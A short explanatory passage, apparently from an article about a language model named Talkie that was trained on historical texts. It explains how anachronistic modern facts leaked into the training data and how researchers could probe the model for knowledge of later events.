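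The modern information came from the training text. A library may record the wrong date for a modern book, and a new edition of an old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues had already used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but some got through. Newer systems that use language models to turn scanned pages into text also sometimes insert modern facts.

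Talkie's answer to a direct question revealed Roosevelt's presidency, but the model may have stored other later events that direct questions would not bring out. Levine and colleagues could look for these by giving it the openings of newspaper reports from the 1930s and checking whether it continues them with the correct outcomes more often than it would by guessing.
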